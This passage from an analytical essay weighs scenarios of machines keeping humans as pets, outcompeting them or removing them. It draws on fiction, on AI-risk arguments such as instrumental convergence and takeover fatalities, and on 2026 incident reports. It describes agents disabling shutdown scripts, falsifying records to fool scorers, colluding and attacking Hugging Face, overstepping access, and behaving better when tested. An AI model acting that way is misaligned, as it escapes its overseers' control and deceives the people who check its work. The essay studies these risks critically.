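Comparing future humans to pet dogs is also optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers a comparison with chickens. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he told the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that people give chickens no rights because they think they are cleverer than chickens. Humans keep far more chickens than dogs. Human affection has harmed even dogs, since breeders gave the pug a face that owners love but that makes it hard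 for the dog to breathe.

### Care, freedom and a way out

Stories about kept humans combine care, freedom and the ability to leave in different ways. A pet dog, for example, gets care but has little freedom and can't decide to leave, while a stray can go where it likes but nobody feeds it.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), sleek black robots called humanoids arrive from the planet Wing IV with a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They will do everything for anyone who signs over his property. Underhill, who sold ordinary robots until the humanoids put him out of business, soon finds that he may not drive or even shave himself, because he might get hurt. Only the humanoids can open the doors of his rebuilt house. They treat unhappiness as an illness and cure it with brain surgery.

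Sledge invented the humanoids to end war, and made sure nobody could tamper with their directive. He tries to destroy the central machine that controls them but fails, and they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful, with no memory of what he made. Underhill quickly assures the humanoids that he is happy too. The humanoids have followed their directive faithfully, but Sledge never set a limit on how much protection a person must accept, and he left no way to add one.

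In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), humanity has lived aboard a spaceship, the Axiom, for seven centuries. The passengers float in chairs, drink their meals from cups and watch screens all day, and they have grown so heavy and weak that they can barely stand. Nobody forbids them to get up. When the robot WALL-E accidentally interrupts one passenger's screen, she looks around and notices that the ship has a pool.

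The passengers can't go home, though, because the ship's autopilot is secretly following an order from a company boss, centuries dead, who wrongly believed that nobody could ever clean up the Earth. The autopilot was never built to check whether the order still made sense. When the captain sees a living plant from Earth, he wants to return, but he has to struggle out of his chair and switch the autopilot off by hand.

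People live much better in the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks (1987–2012). Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds, and nobody needs money or a job. People are also free to take risks that Williamson's humanoids would have forbidden. In *Look to Windward* (2000), they raft down rivers of lava for fun, and some of them have refused to store a copy of their minds, so an accident would kill them permanently.

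Banks's characters can also leave. In his novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a man named Linter decides to stay on 1970s Earth and live as an ordinary human. The Mind in charge of his ship thinks this is foolish, but it removes his bodily enhancements when he asks. A mugger later kills him in New York.

| | Care | Freedom | Power to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Constant | Almost none | None |
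| *WALL-E* | Constant, but it makes people weak | Wide, but hardly anyone uses it | None until the captain switches off the autopilot |
| The Culture | Good, and people may refuse it | Very wide | Yes, as long as the Minds agree |

The last entry is a weakness of the Culture. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The Minds seldom interfere openly, but in *The Player of Games* (1988) they manipulate a champion game player into helping to bring down an empire, and he learns the extent of the manipulation only afterwards. If the Minds changed their policy, people could not stop them, and anyone who wanted to escape would probably need a ship with a Mind in it. Many readers would still happily move there, but they would be relying on the good character that Banks chose to give the Minds.

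### Pets and working animals

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and writer, thinks a superintelligence might keep people because they are useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, Stock (2026) argues that machines have little use for the Earth itself, since they work best in a cold vacuum and water damages them. The planet would be useful to them mainly for its people, who dig up materials and build things.

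Stock imagines a "not-so-bright" AI that decides to turn people into servants without telling them. It would persuade them that it was serving them, and get them to build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry phones that record their conversations, and give it control of their weapons. The scenario is satirical, since people already do most of this voluntarily. They also work late for it and are cheap labor, so a machine would have little reason to get rid of them.

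Usefulness protects a working animal only until something cheaper can replace it, as tractors replaced farm horses. But an owner who loves a dog still feeds it when it is too old to hunt.

Stock describes how humans could stop being useful to machines. If an AI ever wanted to be rid of people, he writes, it could wait a hundred years while they built robots to run the factories and do everything else. It could then switch itself off without warning, leaving people in a dark world they no longer knew how to operate. He doesn't believe in such doomsday stories and tells this one to show how strange the motive would have to be. But after those hundred years the machines wouldn't need human miners either. They would need some other reason to keep people, such as the curiosity or gratitude that Stock also mentions, and a machine might lack both.

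Nor would people be safe just because the machines preferred space. Machines in space could take the sunlight before it reached the Earth.

### The price of sunlight

A machine civilisation that wanted as much energy as possible could build a Dyson sphere, which surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would have to leave a gap for sunlight to keep the Earth alive. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible find this reassuring, because the gap would be so small.

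The Sun's light spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it has travelled the distance *d* to the Earth, it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres, so the share is

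(6.4 × 10^6 / 3 × 10^11)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Machines that left the gap would give up less than a billionth of their income. Surely they could spare that?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that machines wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. Arnault would hardly notice losing that much, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't expect to buy the light, because the machines would sell it only if human goods were worth more to them than what they could make with it themselves.

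He also notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Machines that cared about people could easily keep them alive, even in a much smaller solar system. But the size of the Sun doesn't settle whether machines would do so, because those that didn't care about people would have no reason to keep them alive even in a larger one.

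Yudkowsky doubts that companies would be satisfied with an easygoing machine, which might take a few gigawatts and stop. They want systems that solve hard problems, and the training that produces these also makes them persistent. His example is a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. It had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that such training produces persistence at a set task, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine would want the whole output of the Sun. But if many companies build such machines, a single one that wanted that much could be enough to take it.

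### A very small amount of kindness

In the discussion under *The Sun is big* on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. That is more than a million times $77, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others was right. Defenders of the essay replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, and you are unlikely to be one of them. Another reader objected that people wouldn't be asking for a gift, since they only want to keep the sunlight they already have. Humans often treat taking something away as worse than refusing to give it, but a machine would do so only if it had learned to care about what belongs to whom.

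The best answer to Yudkowsky is that the machines would need a motive to keep people alive, but a very weak one might be enough. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that machines with the wrong goals have already seized power. Keeping people alive would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a slight motive to do so, perhaps picked up in training or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He puts the chance that this motive exists and is strong enough for them to keep people alive at around 70%.

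A tiny wish to keep humans alive might not be enough if the machines were in a hurry, or if several were racing each other and none could accept the delay. The owner of Hammer Co. was kind too, but her kindness didn't save her workers. Such a wish would also do little to stop the machines from killing people during the takeover itself. Greenblatt's overall guess is that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

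A sceptical reader put the chance that the machines would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader's example of a slightly caring machine describes a pet's position well. Suppose the machine loses one point for each person it kills, and gains 1,000 points from a star it uses itself but only 10 from a star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as going without eight million stars, so it lets them live and expands a little more slowly, but it never gives them a star.

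The reader thought training was very unlikely to produce such tidy preferences, and argued that developers who could instil them could probably have prevented the takeover. Nobody has data that could decide between 85% and 15%, and both figures are opinions about how training works. Greenblatt is right that keeping humans would take few enough resources for a weak motive to matter, so the question becomes what exactly the machines care about rather than how much they care.

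Greenblatt thinks a machine with only a very small motive to keep people alive could satisfy it by sheltering them while it boiled the oceans. A machine might also care a great deal about something that only resembles a happy person, and fill its territory with that. Several readers on LessWrong worried more about this kind of care than about indifference, because it could be worse than death. Another asked how a society could respect the property of dogs when anyone could easily cheat them out of everything. People living among superintelligent traders might need an allowance that they couldn't sign away, much as a dog needs an owner to ration its food.

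### Machines as mothers

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because a much cleverer system would find ways around its restraints. He wants developers to deliberately give it "maternal instincts" instead, and has said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes him explaining that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

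The proposal addresses the problem of machines that redesign themselves. At Starmus in 2026 Hinton said that a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. A machine that truly cared about people would likewise choose not to remove that care. This is a sound point about stability, but a machine with a mistaken goal would protect it for the same reason, just as Williamson's humanoids would have refused to let anyone edit their directive.

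Other researchers dislike the picture. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it" and that nobody should have to give up human dignity or agency. A year later, she and Andrew Ng, the co-founder of Coursera, shared the Ai4 stage with Hinton. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Li called AI a tool and that Ng objected to describing it as becoming a separate species. If they are right, humans don't need AI to be like a mother to them, because a tool doesn't keep people as pets. Their view describes most present uses of AI well, but Hinton's proposal is about systems with aims of their own.

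Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than instil human values in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun would build in many simple rules, such as not running people over, along with empathy and subservience to humans, though Hinton expects the subservience to fail.

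The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom TechCentral.ie cites, raises a more basic objection, that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have. So developers can't copy the instinct, but they may not need to, since an aeroplane doesn't copy a bird's muscles. They can't yet show that whatever they build instead will last. Hinton himself said in 2025 that he didn't know how to do it technically, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that no reliable method exists.

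In November 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* made a first attempt to turn Hinton's demand that AI should "care about us more than it cares about itself" into a rule of priority. Suppose a machine gave 1,000 points to a person's safety and could earn 2,000 from a project that endangered her. If it only added up the points, it would go ahead. Under the proposed rule, no project could earn enough points to justify endangering her.

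The rule removes the temptation, but it makes the position of the boundary critical. If care means keeping people from harm, a machine that puts care above everything else will take away the lava raft, and then the razor. Real mothers avoid this because they want their children to grow up, and most children do. Humans would never catch up with a superintelligence, so it would have to want them to run their own lives even though it could always do it better.

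Developers would also have to find out whether they had succeeded. Hinton talks of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI system that recognises a test could act more caringly than usual. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying of today's systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them.

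Even a pet's life takes alignment going at least partly right, because machines that place no value on people have no lasting reason to feed them. A life like the one in Banks's novels takes a good deal more, because the machines would have to value people's freedom as well as their safety, and let a man like Linter walk off into New York.

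## Humans removed as pests or outcompeted as a species

Machines that placed no value on people could get rid of them by treating them as an obstacle, by taking what they need to live, or by outcompeting them. All three already happen to animals. Gardeners kill aphids because they damage roses. A farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs without meaning to harm them. Grey squirrels, which Victorian landowners brought to Britain from America, have replaced the native red squirrel in most of England without anyone intending it. Aphids would be safe if they left the roses alone, but harmless behaviour can't protect frogs when someone wants their marsh, or red squirrels when grey squirrels eat the same nuts.

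### Rossum's robots

Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from the Czech word for forced labour, in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of living matter on a remote island. Its general manager, Harry Domin, hopes that robots will make goods so cheap that nobody has to work. The play goes from this hope to the end of humanity in five steps:

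1. Robots take over the world's work, and governments also buy them as soldiers.
2. People have nothing left to do, and they stop having children.
3. Domin's wife Helena persuades a company scientist to make some robots more like people. One of them, Radius, announces that he wants no master and would rather be master over others.
4. The robots organise. They declare that man is a parasite, and tell one another to kill every human but save the factories, railways and mines.
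5. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

The robots then find that they can't make more of themselves, because Helena has burned the only copy of the recipe and Alquist can't reconstruct it. In the last scene two robots fall in love, and he sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek has to make Radius more human before Radius can resent people. The robots also kill the only people who know how to make robots, although Butler had thought that machines would look after people because they needed people to make more machines. A machine that planned ahead would make sure it could do without people before killing them.

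### Goals that help with other goals

Later writers asked whether a machine without resentment might still harm people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a very capable robot whose only goal was to win at chess. More computers would help it win more games, and it couldn't win any if somebody unplugged it. Unless its designers took great care, he argued, it would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would also resist changes to its goal, since a version with a different goal would win fewer games.

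Nick Bostrom developed this into two claims in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal. He also argued that machines with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and better technology, because these help with almost any other aim. If both claims are true, a machine with a harmless-sounding purpose could still come into conflict with people who might switch it off or who were using something it needed.

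Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips if it runs all day, but there is a 10% chance that its staff will switch it off in the morning before it makes any. Disabling the switch would take the time needed to make 2 paperclips. The machine can expect to make 90 paperclips if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables it. If only paperclips count, it should disable the switch, even if it has none of Radius's pride.

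But if the designers deduct 20 points for tampering, the 98 falls to 78 and the machine scores higher by leaving the switch alone. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore deny that every capable AI must seek power. However, a deduction covers only the kinds of tampering the designers have thought of and can detect.

### Factories that won't stop

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories supplies the survivors of a world war with food and other goods. Five years later the survivors want to make things for themselves, but the factories are using up the raw materials and nobody can tell them to stop.

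Three men destroy a delivery in protest, and the truck radios for instructions and unloads an identical one. They then pretend to be disgusted by the milk, receive a complaints form, and write on it that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The nonsense puzzles the factory, so it sends a humanoid representative. The representative can talk but can't handle concepts, so the men fail to persuade it that the network should shut down.

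Nobody built the network to harm people, and it keeps serving them throughout, but it endangers them by taking what they would need to live without it. Machines that collected the Sun's energy for their own use could similarly leave the Earth dark, even if nobody built them to do harm.

The men finally set neighbouring factories against each other by making them compete for scarce materials. In *R.U.R.*, Domin similarly plans to make robots of different colours and languages in each country so that they will never unite, but they revolt before he can. Dick's men do get their war, but in the ruins of one factory they discover a hidden level still sending out metal seeds, each of which can grow into a miniature factory. Rivalry between machines may protect people for a while, but it also favours the machines that are best at surviving.

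### What the mathematics proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the idea of instrumental goals precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the moves that lead from one to another, and a reward for each situation.

In a simple example, a machine at a junction can either turn left and shut down for good, or turn right and settle in any of three rooms. If each of the four endings has a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown is the best ending in one case out of four, so turning right is the best plan in the other three. With *n* rooms, turning right is best in a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, which is 99% if there are 99 rooms.

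Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result the machine could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of a random number between 0 and 1. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such numbers. So for most goals, the best plan leads to the position with more power, even though none of the goals in the example is about power.

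But developers don't choose goals at random. A goal that ranks shutdown first whenever an operator asks for it would send the machine left however many rooms the hall had. The theorem also applies to perfect plans, and a trained model may act on habits that are far from perfect. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the proof requires particular symmetries in the machine's surroundings and doesn't show that any real system will seek power. Turner himself has since warned against using it to predict what training will produce. The theorem is still an answer to the claim that a machine would seek power only if someone gave it a love of power.

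### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) make the best-known case that superintelligence would kill everyone in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so nobody chooses what a system ends up pursuing.
2. It will probably end up pursuing something other than what its developers rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
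3. Healthy, free human beings are unlikely to be the best means to these strange ends, and the machine could use their resources for something else.
4. People might also switch the machine off or build a rival to it, so it has a reason to remove them early.
5. People would lose such a conflict, because the machine would be better at planning and invention, and they would get no second try.

Step 3 puts people in the position of the frogs, and step 4 puts them in the position of the aphids. To show how this might happen, the book tells the story of Sable, an AI system that hides its intentions from its developers, spreads to other computers and uses human helpers who don't know what they are working for. The story makes the argument easier to picture but no more probable, since every added detail could turn out differently.

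The third step is the easiest to doubt. It assumes that the machine's goals are almost a random draw from everything a mind could want, as in Turner's model, but companies train their models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful. This training could leave the machine with some concern for people, although it might end up caring about something that only resembles a happy person.

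The point about a second try is harder to answer, because developers have to test a system while it is too weak to defeat humans and then rely on the result when it is strong. Tests on the weak system may not show how the strong one will behave, and the system could also detect a test and behave differently during it.

### What AI agents did without permission

Some of the behaviour Omohundro described has begun to appear in small ways. In December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised outside connections, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same year Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that an OpenAI model often disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google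 DeepMind then showed that the model stopped doing this when its instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, so it had apparently disabled the script in order to finish the problems.

The most serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed each other's activity and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

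The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead gives looking up solutions online as a primary reason. It also says that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the answer because they were worried about the scoring, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the record for cheating, and the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

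Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. Gathering such resources is an instrumental goal much like those Bostrom listed. METR also found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own results so that the others could learn something, which Omohundro's chess robot would never do. The agents seem to have picked up goals from one another, and they weren't simply each maximising a score.

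The agents also knew they were doing something wrong. One paused, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack.

None of this shows that the agents had aims that would outlast their tests. Many of them tried to falsify the records of their work, but in the cases METR saw, they always reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, never people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. An agent trying to gain power for the long term would have had good reason to hide from OpenAI's staff. Activity on the board also fell sharply once many of the test runs had ended.

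The evidence doesn't rule out such aims either. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Its investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they say are often unreliable. They might have missed more skilful falsification.

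OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents coincided. The figures partly support this. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In later tests, the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. But OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased while it was training the model, because they sometimes earned rewards. The incident therefore wasn't due only to that week's circumstances, however rare they may have been.

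Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts the incident as a significant loss of control because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's staff couldn't begin to regain control until 19 July, when an alert led them to the agents. They then regained it fairly easily. The company had shut down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July, and it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

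Other incidents in 2026 had various causes. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had mistakenly connected a model to the internet during a security test. In one, the model deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In another, the model broke into accounts unrelated to its task, then stopped. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

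OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had paused internal access to another model after it took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't caught. Mowshowitz thinks models that get around restrictions to finish a task show "early forms of instrumental convergence". That description is fair, although finishing a task is a much smaller goal than any in Bostrom's book.

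The number of incidents is weak evidence of where this is heading. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March, but by then more people were using agents and more were looking for problems. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold examined 59 public cases and found that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Without knowing the cause, people outside the company involved can't tell whether an agent was confused or scheming.

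### When the better competitor wins

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of the Macx family as machines take over the economy. By the third generation, artificial minds descended from human software trade with each other under a system called Economics 2.0, which no human can join without giving up most of what makes them human. These minds, known as the Vile Offspring, dismantle the inner planets to build computers, and the remaining humans retreat to floating cities on Saturn and debate whether to flee the solar system.

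The humans are outcompeted without a war, because they can't afford planets that are worth more when turned into computers and can't understand the trades that determine who gets what.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already made this argument in his nonfiction book *Robot* (1999). He wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies and brains displaced nearly all of the southern marsupials. He argued that in a completely free market, robot companies competing for matter, energy and space would push prices beyond what humans could afford, and people would be "squeezed out of existence".

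Moravec's biological comparison simplifies what happened. Some South American animals, such as armadillos and opossums, moved north and still live there, and several of the marsupial hunters disappeared before their northern rivals arrived. His economic argument is sounder because it extends the case of the worker outbid for farmland to everything people need. He also pointed out that people don't live in a completely free market, and thought that laws and taxes could hold the robots back for a time.

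In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. This requires only that individuals differ, that traits pass from one generation to the next, and that those traits affect how many copies an individual leaves. AI models meet all three conditions, since companies build new models from earlier ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that take over more human roles, deceive when it helps them and hold on to power.

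An example with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 99% of AI agents ask permission before doing anything risky and 1% don't. The bold agents get more done, so their number grows by 20% a month, while the number of cautious agents grows by 10%. The ratio of bold to cautious agents then rises by about 9% a month, and the bold ones become the majority in less than four and a half years, even if no agent changes its behaviour or wants to spread.

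One objection is that people decide which systems to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones, and companies can do the same with AI. If inspectors in the example removed 10% of the bold agents each month, the number of bold agents would grow by only 8%, and their share of the population would slowly shrink. If inspectors removed only 5%, the number would grow by 14%, and their share would still rise. So people can reverse the direction of selection without catching every bold agent, as long as they catch enough.

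The July incident supports both sides. OpenAI locked away the models responsible and stopped work on others derived from them, as a breeder would. But its own training had helped to produce those models. OpenAI chose the score used in training, and whatever raised that score spread, including cheating that nobody noticed at the time. In *R.U.R.*, the company's commercial director says that demand, not the managers, controlled how many robots the factory made. Hendrycks is right if buyers reward results and can't see how a system gets them, but people are the breeders if inspection is good and nobody gains by evading it.

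### Those who would welcome successors

Moravec wasn't greatly alarmed by his own forecast. He saw the robots as "mind children" who would carry on what was best in humanity, and believed people should give them every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute. This is successionism, the view that replacement by machine minds would be acceptable or even good.

In "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described the tools people had invented as their successors, and thought humans would have served a noble purpose as a bridge to something higher. In "The Mind of the Machine" (1968), an essay for Playboy, he asked what the best number of humans would be in a world run by machines. He noted that zero was a possible answer, though not one that people could call trivial, and suggested about a million.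 If the machines came to see more than that as an epidemic, he wrote, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, but he hoped this wouldn't be necessary.

Most of the essay is gentler. Clarke pictured a small, well-educated and mostly nomadic humanity living in a restored wilderness, while the machines pursued their own affairs under the sea or in orbit. He compared these humans to the Amish, who prosper inside a society whose technology they have largely rejected. He suggested that the machines might eventually leave for the stars, or that people might find their role had been to create God rather than to worship him. But the Amish own their farms under laws that protect them as fully as anyone else, and they can vote. Clarke didn't explain why the machines would give people similar protection.

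Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks more intelligent beings will inevitably succeed humans. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity and could stop this, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to regard these beings as their offspring and be proud of them, and he includes enhanced humans among the possible successors.

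There is a serious moral argument for accepting that machines might replace humans. Parents already accept that their descendants will live by values they wouldn't recognise. If machine minds were wiser and happier than humans, it might be mere prejudice to prefer humans because they are made of flesh. Elon Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side.

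Critics reply that children don't normally kill their parents, and that nobody has asked the eight billion people who would be replaced. The successors also might not be conscious. Bostrom warned of a future full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, "a Disneyland with no children". Even if Sutton's four reasons showed that succession will happen, they wouldn't show that it is good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make murder acceptable.

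Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in a 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, that the idea spreads because it comforts people who build AI, letting them feel proud of something that might otherwise frighten them. He may be right about its appeal, but that wouldn't make the idea false.

Successionists also have to say what the successors must inherit. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as the loss of humanity's future, but accept that people who count machine descendants as part of that future could judge it differently if they define what has to continue. Without such a definition, a machine that covered the galaxy with paperclips would also count as humanity's successor. Anyone who hopes for wise and happy successors therefore has as much reason as anyone else to fear that a careless company will build the wrong ones.

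### The case for doubt

Many researchers think this picture rests on a mistake about intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people seek dominance because they descend from social animals for which rank brought food and mates. In their view, intelligence alone doesn't create this drive, so machines won't have it unless someone builds it in. Russell usually answers that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, which is a short version of Omohundro's argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected passwords even though they didn't descend from social animals. But Zador and LeCun are right that a machine's conduct depends on what shaped it, and OpenAI had rewarded these agents for some of the wrong things.

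Stock pointed out that machines also still need people to mine and build for them. A system that killed people now would soon break down, like the robots in *R.U.R.* To avoid this, it would have to wait until machines could do all this work, hide its aims in every test until then, and keep those aims while its developers retrained or replaced it, which they now do every few months. Nothing agents did in 2026 resembles such a long-term plan.

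Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence might soon be able to do without people, because it could design its own industry or get people to build one for it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long machines would still need people after learning to outwit them. If that period lasts many years, people have many chances to notice and respond, but if it is short, they may have none.

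Killing everyone is also much harder than causing a disaster, since scattered survivors might adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step, such as an agent that breaks out of a test, is not evidence for the next. Besides extinction and permanent disempowerment, they count a collapse from which civilisation can never recover as an existential outcome. The chance of reaching any of the three has two parts:

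P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery after it) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% chance that people would fail to recover from one. Together these give a 0.5% risk. If people also have a 2% chance of permanently losing their influence without any catastrophe, the total risk is 2.5%. Proving that people would always recover from a catastrophe would remove only a fifth of that risk.

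Finally, sceptics point out that people learn. Flying, medicine and nuclear power all became safer through standards, inspections and the study of accidents, and after July OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and spent more on monitoring its agents. This is a good reason to expect that developers will fix many of the faults they discover. It is less reassuring about a system that hides its faults, or about a first failure so large that nobody survives to investigate it.

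## Which scenarios are taken seriously as risks, and by whom

Of the futures described so far, only loss of control appears in law. Official reports and a letter from leading economists address mass unemployment. Economic obsolescence, in which production needs no human work, is discussed mainly in a petition, a survey and essays by company heads. No government has a policy on the possibility that machines will keep humans as pets.

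How seriously people take a scenario is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Lawmakers may neglect a likely harm because no one is obviously to blame for it, and a company may talk up an unlikely one because it makes its product sound powerful.

### Official reports and laws

The International AI Safety Report 2026 comes closest to an official scientific view. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the group of more than 100 experts who wrote it, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. They describe loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they judged that existing systems could not yet cause this, though some of the relevant abilities were improving. They also reported that experts disagreed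 about how likely it was.

The experts treat jobs and human autonomy as separate risks and give economic obsolescence no heading of its own. They have found no effect of AI on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for beginners. Their section on autonomy discusses people who rely too much on AI and lose their skills, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do must assess their most powerful models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication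 and power-seeking, much as Omohundro predicted in 2008. Companies must also look for other risks to society as a whole. These could in principle include mass unemployment, but the code doesn't require companies to treat unemployment as such a risk.

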